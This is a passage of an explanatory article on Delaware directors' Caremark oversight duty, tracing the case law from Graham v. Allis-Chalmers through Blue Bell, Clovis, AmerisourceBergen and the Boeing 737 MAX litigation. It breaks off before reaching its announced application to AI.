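# Directors' legal duty to oversee mission-critical risks, and how it applies to AI

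## What the oversight duty is and how Delaware courts arrived at it

The oversight duty is the obligation of a company's directors, under the corporate law of the US state of Delaware, to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Lawyers also call it the Caremark duty, after a health-care company whose shareholders sued its board in the 1990s. A court can order directors who breach the duty to personally compensate the company for the losses that followed. In 2023 the Delaware courts extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run the business. Shareholders usually sue after a disaster, a fine or a scandal, which judges call the "corporate trauma", and they seldom win. The best-known suits concern kickbacks, money laundering, aircraft and contaminated food, but the duty applies in every industry, including to directors of Delaware companies that build or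 use artificial intelligence.

### Boards, shareholders and the duties between them

In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, even if the company operates elsewhere. Caremark had its headquarters in Illinois, and AmSouth, a bank whose shareholders brought a later leading case, had its headquarters in Alabama, but Delaware judges ruled on their boards because both were Delaware corporations. Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, and the state has about 426,000 corporations in all. Suits over directors' conduct go to the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose chief judge is called the Chancellor, and appeals go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court.

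Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and oversees the other officers. Most directors of a large company have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that the board itself must authorise acts such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else, and some of their decisions can ruin the company. The oversight duty concerns what directors must do about conduct they neither ordered nor know about.

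Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company's benefit rather than their own. Gold quotes a Chancery passage describing the classic breach of loyalty, in which a director stands on both sides of a deal or takes a personal benefit that the shareholders do not share. Officers owe the same duties, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in a 2009 ruling cited in *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023).

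Courts enforce the duty of care leniently because of the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors decided in good faith, with due care and in the company's interest. Allen wrote that a judge who thinks a board's decision "stupid" or even "egregious" has no ground for holding the directors liable if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. He reasoned that investors who spread their money over many companies want each of them to take risks, and that directors would approve fewer risky projects if they might have to pay for whatever a court later found imprudent. But the rule protects only decisions, and the loss in an oversight case typically comes from what Allen called "unconsidered inaction".

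If directors harm the company by breaching a duty, the claim against them belongs to the company, which the same directors control. A shareholder can therefore bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Any recovery goes to the company rather than to people it has hurt. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026) recounts one such suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's shareholders sued its board after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and they settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. That money went to Boeing, so any compensation for the victims' families had to come from elsewhere.

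Three legal terms recur in these suits. Demand futility means that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue, and a shareholder who shows this can sue without first asking the board. A books-and-records demand is a shareholder's request to inspect company documents under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. The Delaware Court of Chancery has repeatedly urged shareholders to make this request before they file suit. Exculpation means that a clause in the company's charter frees directors, and to a lesser extent officers, from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Vick, in *Cooking Caremark?*, calls such clauses for directors "ubiquitous".

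### Graham v. Allis-Chalmers: no duty without suspicion

The earliest of the leading cases, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), concerned price-fixing. Allis-Chalmers, an electrical equipment maker, had more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and annual sales above $500 million. It left pricing to managers well below the board. From 1956, some of its employees conspired with rival manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to private utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees, none of them directors, pleaded guilty to eight federal antitrust indictments. Shareholders then sued the directors for the company's losses.

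The shareholders first alleged that the directors knew of the conspiracy. The hearing and depositions turned up no evidence of this, and the federal government had acknowledged that it had nothing likely to convict a director. The shareholders then argued that, even without knowledge, the directors should have had a system of watchfulness that would have caught the conspiracy in time. Their strongest evidence was a pair of 1937 consent decrees that barred Allis-Chalmers and nine other companies from agreeing on uniform prices for condensers and turbine generators. Only three of the sitting directors had heard of the decrees, and all three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong and had consented to avoid the expense of a fight. The justices concluded that the decrees "were notice of nothing". That seems generous to the directors, since two of the three had discussed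 the matter with the third.

The court held that directors may rely on their subordinates' honesty until something makes them suspicious. Until then, they have no duty to "install and operate a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". The court based this largely on the company's size. Directors cannot know all the employees of a company with over 30,000, so they must confine themselves to broad policy and work from summaries and reports, on which a Delaware statute entitles them to rely. The justices also gave the board credit for how it acted once suspicion arose. The directors learned from newspapers in the summer of 1959 that a federal power agency wanted an investigation of identical bids, and grand jury subpoenas followed in November. By February 1960 the board had ordered a policy statement on antitrust, and the company's lawyers were holding meetings with staff. The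 shareholders argued that the board should have done all this years earlier, but the justices said they knew of no rule requiring directors to treat every employee as a potential lawbreaker.

Under the 1963 decision, a director could still be liable if he recklessly trusted an obviously untrustworthy employee, or ignored obvious danger signs "either willfully or through inattention". Inattention is carelessness, so this covered a director who carelessly missed a visible warning. Later courts stopped holding directors liable for that kind of carelessness.

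The shareholders also complained that they could not prove what the directors knew because the trial judge had refused them the company's files. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, calling the request a fishing expedition. The four indicted employees had meanwhile declined to answer questions for fear of incriminating themselves. Knowledge is hard for a plaintiff to prove without access to documents, a difficulty that books-and-records demands later eased.

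### Caremark: a duty to try to have a reporting system

Caremark provided infusion therapy, growth hormone treatment and similar care outside hospitals, with about 7,000 employees in ninety branches. Federal law barred health-care providers from paying for referrals of patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Caremark had contracts with doctors for consulting, research and monitoring patients, and some of those doctors also referred patients to it. The contracts were legal in themselves but could disguise kickbacks. Federal investigators began an inquiry in August 1991. Three years later a grand jury in Minnesota indicted the company, alleging among other things that a Minneapolis physician had received over $1.1 million to induce him to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark marketed.

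The company settled with the authorities and pleaded guilty to mail fraud. It agreed to pay $29 million in criminal fines, $129.9 million on civil claims over its payment practices, $3.5 million for alleged violations of drug-control law and $2 million as a donation to an AIDS programme. It paid a further $98.5 million to private insurers. These payments total about $263 million, though Allen gave the total as approximately $250 million.

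The first shareholder complaint against the directors was dated the day after the Minnesota indictment. The case settled, and the directors paid nothing. The plaintiffs had at first wanted directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but they dropped that demand during negotiations. Caremark promised not to pay for referrals, which was already illegal, and to set up a compliance and ethics committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. A derivative suit generally cannot be settled without the court's approval, as Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains, so Allen had to decide whether these modest promises were a fair exchange for giving up the claims. That depended on what the claims were worth, and therefore on what the law required of a board.

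Allen read *Graham* narrowly, as establishing only that nobody can blame directors for assuming that employees are honest when there is no sign of deception. On a broader reading, directors with no grounds for suspicion did not need any system for finding out what their employees were doing. Allen gave three reasons for thinking that the Supreme Court of 1996 would reject the broader reading. First, its takeover decisions over the previous decade showed that it took the role of the board seriously. Second, a board cannot supervise anything without timely and relevant information. Third, the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime while offering reductions to companies with compliance programmes, and any rational director would have to take this into account.

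He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. The system's level of detail is a matter of business judgment, and no system will catch everything. He accepted that directors of a large modern company need not know the details, but unlike the court in *Graham*, he did not think the company's size excused them from monitoring it altogether.

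Allen wrote that when directors did not know of the wrongdoing, "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would establish the lack of good faith needed to hold them liable. His example was a board that had utterly failed to attempt a reasonable reporting system. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He thought a demanding test helps shareholders as a class because it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

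Caremark's directors easily met the standard. Since 1989, the company and its predecessor had kept a written guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers generally reviewed every year. In February 1993 its outside auditor reported no material weakness in its controls, and that July the company introduced a new ethics manual with a confidential hotline. Lawyers had also advised that the contracts were lawful. Allen found the claims "extremely weak", so he considered the settlement adequate even though it provided little. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $1,025,000 and received $816,000 plus $53,000 in expenses.

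The opinion was weak authority. Allen was a trial judge predicting what a higher court would hold, after a hearing at which both sides wanted the same result, and he warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the respect given to findings made after a trial. He would have approved the settlement even if the new duty had not existed. He also left the duty's legal basis unclear. The complaint alleged a breach of the duty of care, and he analysed it as one, but he made lack of good faith the condition of liability.

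### Stone v. Ritter: two forms of claim, under the duty of loyalty

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard ten years later, in a case about a bank. In 2000, two men opened custodial accounts at a Tennessee branch of AmSouth for a "business venture" that was a Ponzi scheme. More than forty clients of one of the men had invested in it. At least one bank employee had suspicions that year, but AmSouth missed the deadline for filing the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires. In 2004, the company agreed to pay a $40 million fine to avoid prosecution, and regulators imposed a further $10 million civil penalty. Shareholders sued fifteen present and former directors. The shareholders conceded that no warnings, or "red flags", had reached the board, but argued that it had never put proper controls in place.

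In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Justice Holland set out the two forms that an oversight claim can take. In a no-system claim, the plaintiff alleges that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In a red-flag claim, the plaintiff alleges that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. In both, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

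Holland then held that such directors breach the duty of loyalty. In a recent case about the Walt Disney Company, the court had held that bad faith is worse than gross negligence. Its examples included a director who intends to break a binding statute or regulation, and one who intentionally fails to act when she knows she has a duty to act. Holland reasoned that the second example fits a board that knowingly neglects oversight. Good faith is a condition of loyalty rather than a separate duty alongside care and loyalty, because a director cannot be loyal to a company without believing in good faith that she is acting in its best interest. A director who consciously neglects oversight is therefore disloyal, even if she gains nothing by it.

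Moving oversight out of the duty of care affected whether directors could owe damages for failing at it. AmSouth's charter had an exculpation clause, so none of its directors could owe damages for carelessness. The shareholders had not asked the board to sue, so they had to show that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability to excuse that omission. If oversight had remained part of the duty of care, the clause would have removed that likelihood and ended the suit at once. Allen had noted a similar suit against Baxter, Caremark's former parent company, that failed in 1995 partly for this reason. Caremark's own directors had also been ready to rely on their charter clause. Because nearly every large company's charter had such a clause, shareholders could rarely have recovered damages from directors under a Caremark duty based on care.

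The claim survives if it is brought under the duty of loyalty, because a charter can excuse carelessness but not bad faith. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, a guide for in-house lawyers, adds that the company generally cannot reimburse directors facing such a claim, and that their liability insurance may have gaps. (The guide wrongly credits the loyalty theory to the Caremark ruling, which came ten years before it.) But the plaintiff must prove the directors' state of mind, because even very bad oversight is not enough unless they knew that they were falling short.

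AmSouth's shareholders fell far short. Their complaint incorporated a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which regulators had made the bank commission, and the report undermined their case. It described a compliance department of nineteen people, an officer for money-laundering rules who had briefed the board in each of the past five years, and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders had also used a Section 220 demand to obtain the bank's anti-money-laundering policy, which the board had adopted four months before learning of the government's investigation.

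The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau had found that the same programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", which AmSouth neither admitted nor denied. That finding concerned how well the programme worked, and it did not affect the outcome because Holland had to decide only whether the directors had made an honest attempt to have one. He wrote that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". Delaware judges still follow this reasoning. In August 2026, Zurn dismissed a second suit over Boeing's safety record, writing that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

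### Carelessness and bad faith in one boardroom

A hypothetical company, Harwick, illustrates the limits of the oversight duty. It services elevators in tall buildings, and the law requires it to inspect their brakes every year. A worn brake fails, an elevator falls and two people die. Harwick pays a large fine, and a shareholder sues the board.

Suppose the directors had received a safety report every quarter, and the latest one showed brake faults rising from three to seven. They discussed it briefly and accepted the chief engineer's explanation that new sensors were catching more faults. More careful directors would have asked for the inspection records. The directors were at worst negligent, and Delaware directors do not pay damages for ordinary negligence, because even a breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence.

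Or suppose that management proposed handing all brake inspections to an outside contractor, and the directors approved the plan in five minutes without reading it or asking whether the contractor was qualified. They sincerely believed it was a good deal for Harwick. A court could well find that they were grossly negligent and breached their duty of care. But if Harwick's charter has the usual exculpation clause, the directors would owe no damages.

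Now suppose that the company's top lawyer had told the directors in writing that nobody was reporting brake faults to them and that they were responsible for fixing this. They understood, but agreed to change nothing because written reports might be awkward in court. That is bad faith, and it supports a no-system claim. A red-flag claim would fit if the directors had read reports showing that mechanics were signing off inspections that never took place, and had knowingly done nothing. The charter clause would not protect them in either case.

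The deaths and the fine are the same in each case. The directors who approved an unqualified contractor may have endangered more passengers than those who preferred not to know, but they owe no damages because they meant well.

Boards rarely write down a decision to neglect their duty, so plaintiffs have to prove it by inference. Allen had described a lack of good faith as "evidenced by" a sustained failure of oversight, so if the failure is complete enough, a judge may infer that the directors knew of it. Neither Allen nor Holland had to decide how complete it must be, because the boards in their cases had working committees and regular reports. According to ACC Docket, Delaware courts were reluctant to entertain oversight claims for more than two decades after 1996. Then, in 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court took up the case of an ice cream maker whose board had no committee for food safety,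 a risk so central to the business that the justices called it "mission critical".

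## Blue Bell: the listeria outbreak and mission-critical risk

Blue Bell Creameries was one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 some of its ice cream carried listeria, a bacterium that causes a dangerous infection, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled its products in stages, eventually recalling all of them. It also shut down every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. Fortune (2015) counted five occasions that year when the company learned of listeria and took only limited action, a pattern food-safety experts call "recall creep".

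With nothing to sell, Blue Bell ran short of cash. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) describe the rescue in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A private equity fund provided a $125 million credit facility and bought a $100 million warrant to acquire a large stake in the company. The fund could also appoint one director, who would hold a third of the board's votes. The deal diluted the existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, demanded to see the company's books and records, then sued Blue Bell's managers and directors on the company's behalf. Zeberkiewicz and Greco's law firm had defended two of the people sued.

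Marchand alleged that management knew of the danger before the outbreak. According to a case summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, regulators sent notices about problems at all three plants between 2009 and 2014, and management left these notices out of its regular reports to the board. Managers also received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case brief *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Marchand found no mention of those ten reports in that year's board minutes.

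### Why one court dismissed the suit and another revived it

Vice Chancellor Slights of the Court of Chancery dismissed the entire complaint in September 2018. The claim against the managers failed on demand futility because he saw reason to doubt the impartiality of directors holding only seven of the board's fifteen votes. The oversight claim against the directors failed because Blue Bell did have controls. Managers reported regularly to the board on operations, including audits of the plants, and the complaint did not allege that the company lacked any monitoring system the law required. In Slights's view, Marchand was complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not enough for a no-system claim. This was a reasonable reading of *Stone v. Ritter*.

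In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, and Chief Justice Strine's opinion revived both claims. On the first, he found reason to doubt the impartiality of one more director, which brought the count to eight votes of fifteen. The director, Blue Bell's retired finance chief, owed part of his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a fundraising campaign for a local college, which then named a building after the director. Slights had been impressed that the director once voted, against the chief executive's wishes, to split the chief executive's top jobs. Strine thought it was much easier to vote against a friend on a question of governance than to sue him.

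On the oversight claim, Strine asked whether the directors had tried to set up a system that brought food-safety information to the board itself. He listed what Marchand's complaint, drawn from the company's own records, said was missing or wrong:

- The board had no committee responsible for food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required management to tell the board about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
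- The board had no schedule, such as once a quarter or twice a year, for considering the main food-safety risks.
- Management received warnings in the period before the outbreak, which the court called red and yellow flags, but the board's minutes did not mention them.
- The board had received a different picture of food safety from the one those warnings gave.
- The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety at all.

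Strine inferred from the importance of the subject that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, since nothing in this list proves it directly. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the key passage, under which a court may infer that a board did not make the good-faith effort *Caremark* requires if it made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Any director of an ice cream company would realise that contaminated ice cream could kill customers and ruin the business, so a board that sets up nothing to watch for it is hard to excuse as merely forgetful. The inference would be weaker for a minor risk, which busy directors could simply overlook.

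### Why inspections and manuals did not count

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company already had plenty of food-safety controls. Federal and state rules governed its plants, government inspectors visited regularly, and employees had safety manuals. The argument has some appeal because inspectors know far more about listeria than a typical director does.

Strine answered that all of this took place below the board. An inspector who finds a problem reports it to the company, and the directors hear of it only if managers pass it on. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers had no instructions to do so and did not. Even if the company had followed the regulations, that would not show that the directors had tried to keep themselves informed. Paul, Weiss concluded in *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties by Failing* (2019) that a board may fail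 in its duty simply by leaving compliance entirely to management.

The directors also pointed to management's regular reports on operations. Strine wrote that if discussing operations in general terms were enough to defeat a claim, "*Caremark* would be a chimera", because managers at practically every company give their boards such reports. He gave little weight even to minutes recording that the plants had passed an outside sanitation audit. One favorable report does not show that the board would also have learned of problems this way.

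Like Allen in *Caremark*, he left the design of the system to the directors, who need only "try" to put one in place. Zeberkiewicz and Greco advised boards to put their main risks on the agenda at fixed intervals and to keep fuller minutes, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit will have little else to rely on. A cynical board could do both without learning anything about those risks.

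The ruling did not find Blue Bell's directors liable. They had asked for dismissal before any evidence was heard, and at that stage a Delaware court takes the complaint's specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff had alleged enough to meet the *Caremark* standard, according to Lockwood (2019) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*. The parties later settled, so no court decided after a trial what the directors had known or whether they had acted in bad faith. Blue Bell itself pleaded guilty in May 2020 to two misdemeanour counts of distributing adulterated ice cream, but the company's guilt does not establish what its directors knew. According to the Justice Department, the company paid $17.25 million in criminal penalties (*Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*) and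 agreed to pay a further $2.1 million over ice cream sold to federal facilities.

### From ice cream to clinical trials

Strine called food safety at Blue Bell "essential and mission critical", and the phrase came into common use. A mission-critical risk is one so central to a company's business that the board itself must have a way to monitor it. This definition is clearer about what the board must do than about which risks qualify, and Strine offered no test. His other descriptions of food safety suggest what he had in mind. It was the company's most central issue of both consumer safety and legal compliance, and it affected everything Blue Bell sold.

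Slights applied the new ruling in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), less than four months after the Supreme Court reversed him. It was the first decision after *Marchand* to let an oversight claim go forward, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). Clovis was developing cancer drugs and had none on the market. Its main prospect was a lung cancer treatment called Roci, and it was racing AstraZeneca for a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year.

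The key measure in Roci's trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. The shareholders alleged that the trial's standard protocol counted a response only if a second scan confirmed it. Clovis's managers included unconfirmed responses and told the public that the rate was about 60%. From June 2014 the directors saw figures that showed this, including a slide marked "Unconfirmed". In July 2015 they all signed a prospectus that gave the 60% figure, for a share sale that raised more than $316 million. That November, after questions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%. Its shares immediately fell 70%, erasing more than $1 billion of market value.

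This board had a committee responsible for compliance with FDA rules and reviewed the trial at every meeting, so Slights saw little prospect for a no-system claim. He let the suit proceed as a red-flag claim because the directors were experts, the rule was well known in their industry, and, on the facts alleged, they had watched management break it and done nothing. He wrote that a warning counts only if a careful observer could see it, but that such an observer's gaze is "fixed on the company's mission critical regulatory issues".

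The concept of mission-critical risk had determined what Blue Bell's directors needed a system to monitor, and in Clovis it also determined which warnings a judge would expect directors to notice once they had one. The concept now also applied beyond consumer safety law, to a clinical trial protocol that Clovis had chosen for itself, although FDA approval depended on following it. Slights tied the stricter scrutiny to positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, and said that courts were less willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks.

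He had doubts about the rest of the shareholders' case. The directors maintained that the FDA accepted unconfirmed responses in interim results, and he could not decide whether that was true before hearing evidence. He also warned in a footnote that the shareholders might struggle to connect the board's failure to the company's losses, because Roci may not have worked even with proper oversight.

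### A subsidiary three levels down

Blue Bell and Clovis were "monoline" companies, the lawyers' term for companies that depend on one product. AmerisourceBergen, a large distributor of medicines, was not. The suit against its directors and officers concerned a pharmacy, three levels below the parent company, that only prepared pre-filled syringes of cancer drugs. Drug makers put slightly more in each vial than the patient needs. Potter Anderson's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* describes allegations that the pharmacy pooled these leftovers to fill extra syringes for sale, in unclean conditions and without the required sterility tests. Technicians allegedly earned larger bonuses for getting more syringes out of the leftovers.

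According to the complaint, the board never discussed drug safety at a meeting while the programme ran. AmerisourceBergen kept the pharmacy outside its compliance programme, even though an independent report in 2007 and a law firm's review in 2010 had both found deficiencies. A former chief operating officer of the specialty drugs division then brought a whistleblower suit, and federal prosecutors sent a subpoena. The shareholders alleged that the board did not fix the pharmacy in response to either. The division eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, paid a $260 million criminal penalty and settled civil claims for $625 million, according to Midpage's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. John C. Chou*, a summary of a later ruling in the case.

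In August 2020 Vice Chancellor Glasscock refused to dismiss the suit. He thought it likely that the board had no effective reporting system, but he based his decision mainly on the warnings it had allegedly ignored. He reasoned that AmerisourceBergen's directors had to oversee the company more rigorously because it worked in a heavily regulated industry in which the rules protected people's health. The pharmacy's small size within the group did not matter.

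The case ended differently, with the judge dismissing it in November 2023. The board had appointed a special litigation committee, a body with the power to investigate a derivative suit and ask the court to end it. Its only member, Dennis Nally, spent seven months on the inquiry, which included 77 interviews and produced a 365-page report. He concluded that the directors had run an adequate compliance system and had responded to the warnings. The shareholders objected to his social ties with a former chairman, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Finds that Directors’ Membership at Same Golf Club Is Not Disabling or Suspicious* (2023) reports that the judge found these too weak to matter. The judge had earlier found bad faith plausible based on the complaint, but he now thought the shareholders were unlikely to prove it.

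### Which risks are mission critical in a company with many products?

Jones Day argued in 2019 that the category of mission-critical risks should stay narrow. Blue Bell had one product, and the contamination of that product nearly destroyed the company. If a risk is mission critical only when it threatens the company's survival, the risks at Blue Bell and Clovis qualify easily, but the risk from AmerisourceBergen's syringes does not, because the company closed the pharmacy in 2014 and carried on distributing medicines. Glasscock's reasoning suggests instead that a risk is mission critical if the law regulates the activity to protect health and safety. But a large drug or food company has dozens of such activities, and its board cannot watch them all closely.

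Whether a risk counts as mission critical depends heavily on how broadly it is described. Suppose a food group earns 2% of its revenue from ice cream and the rest from bread, soup and frozen meals. Listeria in one ice cream plant would affect only a small part of its business, but food safety would affect everything it sells. A plaintiff will describe the risk broadly and the directors will describe it narrowly. Both descriptions are accurate, and *Marchand* gives a judge no rule for choosing between them because they were nearly equivalent at Blue Bell. Boeing also has many products, but in 2021 the Court of Chancery readily treated aircraft safety as mission critical there.

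Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a judge considers the question only after something has gone wrong, when the risk that materialised will look central. The directors' main protection is that they are liable only if they acted in bad faith. If the food group's board had discussed which risks mattered most, set up reporting on bread and frozen meals, and honestly judged that ice cream could be left to management, it would at worst have made a mistake. Directors who had never considered which risks mattered most would find it much harder to argue that they had tried to do their duty.

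## Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, which followed the two 737 MAX crashes, Zurn (2021) let two claims against Boeing's directors go forward: that they had no system for monitoring airplane safety, and that they ignored red flags. Airliners brought in about 62% of Boeing's revenue in 2017, and the judge found in a single sentence that their safety was mission critical. Whether the board had tried to monitor it was a harder question, because the directors met regularly, had five committees and heard from the chief executive every month. The judge took her facts from the complaint and Boeing's own documents, and no trial tested them.

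### The software and its sensor

In 2010 Airbus announced a fuel-efficient jet that soon began taking customers from Boeing's ageing 737. Designing a new airplane could have taken Boeing a decade. In August 2011 the board approved a quicker plan to fit the 737 with larger engines, and it let the chief executive decide the rest without further approval. The directors asked about the schedule, staffing, the choice of engine and the penalties in customers' contracts. Three people who were present recalled that no director asked how the engines would affect safety.

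The new engines had to sit differently on the wings, which made the plane tend to tilt upwards in flight. When aerodynamic remedies failed, Boeing turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS would act only if the plane was both climbing at a steep angle to the oncoming air and accelerating sharply vertically. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing changed it so that a steep angle alone could trigger it. A single external sensor measured this angle, and birds, lightning or freezing weather could disable that type of sensor. If the sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

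In 2013 some of Boeing's engineers proposed a feature that would detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked in writing whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After the 2016 change, Boeing concluded in internal analyses that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. It assumed that the pilot would take four, so it rated the danger as almost inconceivable. Boeing never updated the safety assessment of MCAS that it had given the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 2014.

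Boeing was also promising airlines that pilots of the older 737 could train for the new one on a tablet computer, without expensive simulator sessions. That depended on the FAA accepting that the two planes were very similar. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had lied to the regulators "(unknowingly)". He still urged the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. The manuals for US airlines did not substantively describe MCAS.

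Every plane should also have had an alert for a faulty sensor. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert worked only for airlines that had bought an $80,000 add-on. At least 80% of the planes it delivered, including both that crashed, had no working alert. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about the problem until after the first crash.

### What reached the board between the crashes

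On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had repeatedly forced the plane's nose down while the pilots searched an emergency handbook that did not mention the system. Boeing began revising the software within days after the flight recorder was recovered. The FAA estimated that without a fix MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing reached a similar conclusion in its analysis.

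Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors a week after the Lion Air crash. In a half-page email, he mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator but not MCAS, and said Boeing believed the fleet was safe. On 12 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg told the board that this was "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew for the crash.

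The board first convened on 23 November, for a call that Muilenburg described as "optional" because many directors had plans for the weekend. Nobody kept minutes. Management's talking points explained MCAS and a planned software change, so the directors may have learned of MCAS then. But the talking points also included assurances that existing procedures covered the problem.

The crash first appeared on the board's formal agenda in mid-December. Over two days of meetings, the board allotted five minutes to eight "watch items", including the disruption to 737 MAX deliveries, and another five to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs, unless it later decided that one was appropriate. Early that year, Muilenburg and Boeing's general counsel learned of the technical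 pilot's text messages. Boeing gave the messages to criminal investigators in February but not to the FAA until October.

On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing all 157 people on board and raising the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The pilots had followed Boeing's emergency procedures. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

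### Five committees, none of them for safety

Boeing's board had committees for audit, finance, pay, special programmes and governance. None was responsible for airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. Several American airlines, including Southwest, Delta and United, had board-level safety oversight. A former Boeing director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

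The audit committee handled risk in general, but it concentrated on whether Boeing had the cash and suppliers to build planes quickly, and never examined the safety of the 737 MAX. In December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, the chief compliance officer's update on risks still left out product safety. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board fielded engineers' concerns, but middle managers ran it and it had no way of reporting to the directors. Some employees' complaints about the 737 MAX reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

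Airplane safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Muilenburg's monthly summaries focused on deliveries, costs and competitors, and he decided what went into them. At the hearing, Zurn asked the directors' lawyer for an example of the board telling management that it expected safety reports. The lawyer could not point to a written protocol, and said that managers raised safety issues when they thought the board should hear about them. The directors had therefore let the managers they were overseeing decide what the board would learn.

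Zurn went through the same list of missing structures as in *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case, because she found the two complaints "remarkably similar". She said the list is not a set of requirements.

The directors answered that they had discussed safety often. They pointed to slides that called it an "enduring value", factory visits, and regular updates on the FAA's certification of the plane. Zurn thought the slides were slogans and the updates were for tracking schedules and revenue. Other presentations that mentioned safety were about injuries to factory workers.

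The certification argument was stronger than the others, since a director might reasonably expect an expert regulator to catch a dangerous design. Zurn rejected it for the reason given in *Marchand*, that passing a regulator's review does not show that the board was monitoring anything. The complaint suggested another reason to reject it, since directors who relied on the FAA were largely relying on management again. The FAA often let Boeing regulate itself, and it had approved the training based on what Boeing told it about MCAS.

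Through books-and-records demands, the shareholders had obtained about 44,100 documents, totaling more than 630,000 pages, which they used to show how little the board had discussed safety. Zurn inferred that Boeing would have produced anything that helped the directors, so if the documents recorded no discussion of safety, she could assume there had been none.

### The first crash as a red flag

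A red-flag claim normally depends on the board having a reporting system, but the shareholders argued that Boeing's board had none and had also ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. Zurn did not decide whether the law allows both claims at once. She reasoned that if the directors did have a system, as they claimed, they had still ignored the crash. They could hardly have missed it, because newspapers reported its causes in detail, whereas accounting fraud can stay hidden from a board that has no internal system for detecting it.

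She held that the board had treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem and then chosen not to investigate, which went beyond responding badly. The files contained no record of a director asking for written information about MCAS, the sensor or the FAA's approval, even after the press had contradicted Muilenburg.

This part of the ruling is more open to doubt than the no-system finding. After the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive but let the plane keep flying, and many boards would wait for accident investigators to report. If the board honestly believed its chief executive, it was gullible, which is a form of carelessness. Zurn wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short, but "should have been aware" describes negligence, which is not enough for an oversight claim.

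### The directors' own words

The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Strine had inferred this in *Marchand* from the importance of food safety and the absence of any system to monitor it, and Zurn was willing to do the same. But she thought she had stronger evidence, because the directors had written and spoken about what a board ought to do.

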